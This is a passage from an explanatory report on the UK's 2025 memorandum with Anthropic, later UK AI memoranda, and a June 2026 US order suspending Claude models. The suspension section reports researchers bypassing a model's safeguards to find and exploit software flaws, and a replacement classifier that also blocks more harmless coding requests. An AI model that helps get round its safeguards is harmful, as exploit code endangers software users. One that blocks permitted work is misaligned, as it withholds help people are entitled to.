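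The first results came out in February 2025, the month of the memorandum. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) analysed over four million conversations with Claude. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up 37% of use. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters in only about 4%. Augmentation accounted for 57% of conversations and automation for 43%. These figures describe early chatbot use, before AI agents became common, and are now mainly of historical interest.

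Later editions added comparisons between countries. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that the country's use is in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025 the UK scored above 2, and in the January 2026 edition it was among the five countries with the most total use. Both figures suggest that British people took up Claude early, but they measure only one product's popularity, not its effect on British jobs.

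### What usage data cannot show about jobs

In the accountant's case, for example, the Index records that somebody asked for help with a task that accountants do. It does not record whether the person was an accountant or a student practising for an exam, whether Claude's answer was right, how much time it saved, or whether the employer later hired fewer trainees.

The Index could show the same sharp rise in conversations about translation for several reasons. Translators might be working faster with Claude's help, which could raise their earnings. Businesses might have stopped paying translators, which would destroy jobs. Or holidaymakers might be translating menus that nobody would have paid to have translated, which would do neither. The split between automation and augmentation does not reveal the effect on jobs either, because a worker who automates a dull task may keep the job, while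 augmentation that makes one worker twice as productive may make a colleague redundant.

Claude has been especially popular with programmers, so its users are also not a representative sample of people who use AI, let alone of the workforce. The totals can also change for commercial reasons. If programmers switch from the chatbot to a separate coding tool, programming will appear to shrink in the chatbot's figures even as AI writes more code. The list of tasks is American, so it is an imperfect guide to British occupations.

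Governments can still use the Index to identify occupations that deserve a closer look, then check payroll records, vacancies and wages for those occupations. Official surveys can establish how many firms use AI, but they are slow and rarely cover individual tasks.

Officials can use the Index without a memorandum because Anthropic publishes the reports and much of the data, so a citation by a British department would not show that the agreement had made a difference. Better evidence would be unpublished UK figures supplied by Anthropic, or joint work to link Claude usage with the government's employment data. The memorandum commits the company to neither. Narayan's examples in March 2026 came from public services and security, and none involved economic data.

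### Science, startups and universities

Narayan also gave no example from science, startups or universities, though his answer was short and he did not present it as a complete list. Some activity in these areas followed the memorandum, but it is only loosely connected to the text.

The most substantial case in science came through AISI, which launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, a fund of more than £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI under control. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and several charities, so it looks more like an extension of AISI's own programme than a product of the agreement with Anthropic. The data-poisoning study, which had authors from the Alan Turing Institute, likewise grew out of the security partnership.

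In April 2025, less than two months after the memorandum was signed, the London School of Economics became one of the first customers for Claude for Education, a version of the chatbot for universities. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because Anthropic announced the deal together with similar ones at two American institutions, Northeastern University and Champlain College, that had no connection to the memorandum.

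The memorandum's effect on British startups is the hardest to assess because the parties described the support as "drawing on" Anthropic's systems and tools, which any startup that pays for Claude already does. To show that the memorandum added something, Anthropic or the government would have to identify help that a British firm could not have bought, such as free credits, engineering support or early access to a model.

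## Reception and comparison with other UK agreements

### The response in February 2025

Most of the coverage reported the memorandum together with the renaming of AISI, which the government had announced in the same press release. Coulter (2025), in *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*, mentioned both in the opening sentence. Coulter also wrote that the partners would look for ways to cut costs, an aim that does not appear in the memorandum. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, covered the two more separately, calling the deal a first for the government but noting that it was not exclusive and that nobody had mentioned financial terms.

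The main objection from civil society came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent London research body that studies AI's effects on society. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, told Meyer that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and that the government no longer seemed to prioritise this problem. He said a "pared back approach" could neglect a range of harms that ministers had promised to tackle through AISI, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would address them.

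The government had already given its answer when Kyle said that the institute's work would not change and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. Hogarth was right about the main emphasis, but Meyer noted that Rishi Sunak's government had also asked the institute to study social questions, such as the manipulation of public opinion and bias in systems used by the emergency services, and that the institute had invited grant applications on them. Bias, Birtwistle's subject, was now explicitly excluded, so the institute's work did change in that area. Meyer's other worry, that AISI no longer seemed to be watching for AI that escapes human control, was mistaken, as Kyle's letter to Onwurah and the later Alignment Project both show.

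Birtwistle was criticising the new name and the narrower remit rather than the memorandum. Few people seem to have criticised the memorandum that month, perhaps because it contained so little to object to. More did so later, as DSIT signed similar agreements with other companies.

### The later UK memoranda

DSIT had published at least six more such memoranda by June 2026. The first, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA* (2025), concerns telecoms research in universities and has little in common with Anthropic's. A week later, DSIT published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025). Cohere is a Canadian developer of language models, and its memorandum covers defence as well as public services. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and the *Memorandum of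 Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December.

On 8 June 2026 DSIT published two memoranda with companies founded in Britain. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026), with a maker of AI video tools, is mostly about training workers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), with a voice AI company, is closer to the Anthropic memorandum. The table compares the five agreements that cover both public services and research with AISI.

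| Company and publication date | Public services | Security research | Infrastructure or investment | Science | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 February 2025 | Access to government information online | Continues existing work with AISI | Supply chain and future infrastructure, to be explored | To be explored | Voluntary, not binding |
| Cohere, 16 June 2025 | Tools for civil servants; data analysis, for example in health | Possible research with AISI | None | Models and expert support for research fellows | Voluntary, not binding |
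| OpenAI, 21 July 2025 | Uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Possible new information-sharing programme with AISI | Possible role in AI Growth Zones | Possible research infrastructure | Voluntary, not binding |
| Google DeepMind, 11 December 2025 | Possible "Gemini for Government"; a version of Gemini for the school curriculum | Priority access to models for AISI; joint research | Support for automated laboratories | Priority access to scientific models | Voluntary, not binding; lasts 36 months; no financial commitments |
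| ElevenLabs, 8 June 2026 | Accessible and multilingual information | Continues voice research with AISI | Continued investment in its UK operations | None | Voluntary, not binding |

The Anthropic memorandum gave officials a pattern for later agreements. It sets out plans to explore uses in public services and work with AISI, lists some further possibilities, and ends with a statement that none of it is binding. Officials reused its clumsy sentence about procurement word for word in the OpenAI agreement, although they had improved its wording for Cohere five weeks earlier. The ElevenLabs agreement, which came sixteen months after Anthropic's, returns to the aim of improving how citizens find government information online, with particular attention to disabled people and speakers of other languages.

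OpenAI's memorandum covers more than Anthropic's, but its commitments are scarcely firmer. It includes AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants to speed up the building of data centres, but says only that the parties may explore OpenAI's participation. Like Anthropic, OpenAI already had a presence in the public sector. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* says that officials were using its GPT-4o model in Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations.

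Only the Google DeepMind agreement adds much of substance. British scientists "will receive priority access" to named systems, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and the weather-forecasting model WeatherNext. AISI is to have priority technical access to the company's frontier models, which Anthropic did not promise in its memorandum. The agreement does not define "priority", which could mean access a month before release or a day before. The general terms also bar the parties from processing personal data together without a separate agreement.

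The AI Security Institute (AISI) signed its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind at the same time. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two would share data, publish together and study how AI affects economic activity. The Economic Index clause in the Anthropic memorandum addresses the same economic question, but it has the government draw on a series that Anthropic produces by itself, while AISI's researchers take part in the Google DeepMind study.

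### Anthropic's agreement with Australia

Anthropic has signed similar documents with other countries. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports one with Singapore on AI safety and model evaluation. The closest comparison is the memorandum that Amodei and the Australian minister Tim Ayres signed on 1 April 2026. It also has no legal force, and its text (Australian Government, 2026) covers mostly the same topics as the British one: technical exchanges with a national AI safety institute, startups, supply chains and the public service.

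Australia asked for more than the UK in two places. Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres, a standard the company did not write. The parties also name industries in which they want to use the Economic Index, including agriculture and natural resources. Australian officials can therefore ask for specific work, whereas the UK has only a general hope that the data will inform policy. Australia had the advantage of going second, and Anthropic might also want to build there.

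### Deliverables and privileged access

Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* described OpenAI's memorandum as "nebulous and non-committal", a criticism that applies at least as well to Anthropic's. Engadget also noted that the loose terms leave the government free to accept a better offer from Anthropic. In June 2026, The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs* described the UK's whole series of AI agreements as signalling "intent rather than obligation".

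When an MP asked about measurable deliverables in March 2026, Narayan did not say whether there were any. He mentioned Anthropic's assistant for GOV.UK and said that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation", without specifying what OpenAI was making. The only work he mentioned involving Google DeepMind was AISI's general collaboration with all three companies, even though the Google DeepMind memorandum gave him the most to report on. His answer suggests that there were no deliverables to name.

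His answer is defensible, because a memorandum comes at the start of a relationship, before anyone knows what will work, and targets belong in the contract for a particular project. But this defence holds only if the government publishes the project's terms and results, and it has published no evaluation of the free GOV.UK pilot. Ministers have been more specific elsewhere. In October 2026 they announced a biosecurity laboratory, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in technology credits, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity*. The laboratory has no evident connection with either company's memorandum.

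Large companies may also gain from the relationship itself. Engadget suggested that if regulators come to depend on a company's tools, they will be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions. The Anthropic memorandum's only protection against favouritism is the single sentence on procurement. DSIT used stronger wording for Google DeepMind, stating that participation will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest. Australia went further and also ruled out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions, which comes closest to addressing Engadget's concern. Such clauses cannot remove officials' familiarity with a supplier or prevent the supplier from learning what officials want.

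Some of this contact is useful, though. Speaking about technology purchasing in general, Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that government often fails to talk to suppliers early enough, historically for fear of legal challenge, and so misses what the market could offer. He also said that it often does not fully understand what it is buying, or how one purchase will limit later ones. His first point makes DSIT's conversations with Anthropic look sensible. His second is a reason to have such conversations with many suppliers at once, through public notices that any company can answer, as DSIT did before the GOV.UK tender.

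The choice of Synthesia and ElevenLabs shows that a company does not have to be American to get a memorandum, though it probably has to be well funded, since ElevenLabs had raised $781 million by the time it signed.

### The American order of June 2026

The objection that Britain depends too heavily on American suppliers was mostly theoretical until the summer of 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington, late on Friday evening in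 Britain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

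British users lost access to the two models along with everyone else, though older versions of Claude kept working. GOV.UK Chat was almost certainly unaffected, because GDS had launched it weeks before Fable 5 existed. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) was more concerned that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build products on American models would always lag behind.

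Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, attributes the same phrase to White House officials. The refusal is known from anonymous briefings, but Britain did not get an exemption.

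The suspension lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with American officials.

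Anthropic also promised to give the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. It made no matching promise to Britain, and by September American officials were asking to test new models before AISI did. The memorandum had listed "securing the supply chain for advanced AI" among the subjects to explore. The order showed that a British agreement with Anthropic could do little to secure that supply chain, because Anthropic had to obey another government.

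### What Britain could do about dependence

In the Lords on 16 June, Baroness Kidron asked whether growing dependence on American companies in health, education and security was a critical vulnerability. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* noted that Baroness Lloyd did not directly address the national security point. Lloyd described a plan to build "leverage", meaning Britain would make things other countries cannot do without. The government was putting £1.6 billion into this, made up of the Sovereign AI fund and £1.1 billion for AI hardware, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

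Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, wanted a British model instead, and said the institute could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Lloyd offered only to take the idea back to her department. A model built for millions would be far weaker than Fable 5, although it might be good enough to summarise government guidance. The other plan, for British chips, might give ministers bargaining power in several years, but it would not have restored anyone's access that June.

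Another peer asked about AISI's powers. He said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. He asked for a legal power to delay dangerous models. Lloyd confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not address the claim about the release. She said existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

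A cheaper precaution is to design systems so that one model can replace another, as a Gartner analyst recommended to Computer Weekly. GDS has already done this with GOV.UK Chat. This protects well against losing one company's model, but much less well if the replacement is also American and the US government restricts both. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, warned that the June order might be only the beginning of such controls. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) concluded that Britain could not rely on allies and had to fund its startups better.

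The government was still answering such questions in December, when David Reed asked whether the Foreign Secretary had discussed with the US either Anthropic's pause before its next model or proposals to let the US government halt AI development. Elmore replied that the government regularly talks to the US about AI, but did not say whether these two subjects had come up. Elmore pointed instead to the prime minister's call for an international agreement on four "guardrails" and to Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

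### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026 and caused a separate dispute about the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the public research funder he chaired. Two days later, in her letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called his plan to keep both posts "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

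Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September, after the conflict of interest had become public, saying that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The science minister, McDonald (2026), then told Onwurah that officials had known of his plans to take the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, including that he would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic.

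McDonald let him stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger rules on conflicts of interest. His letter does not mention the memorandum either, and there is no evidence that it played any part in the appointment.
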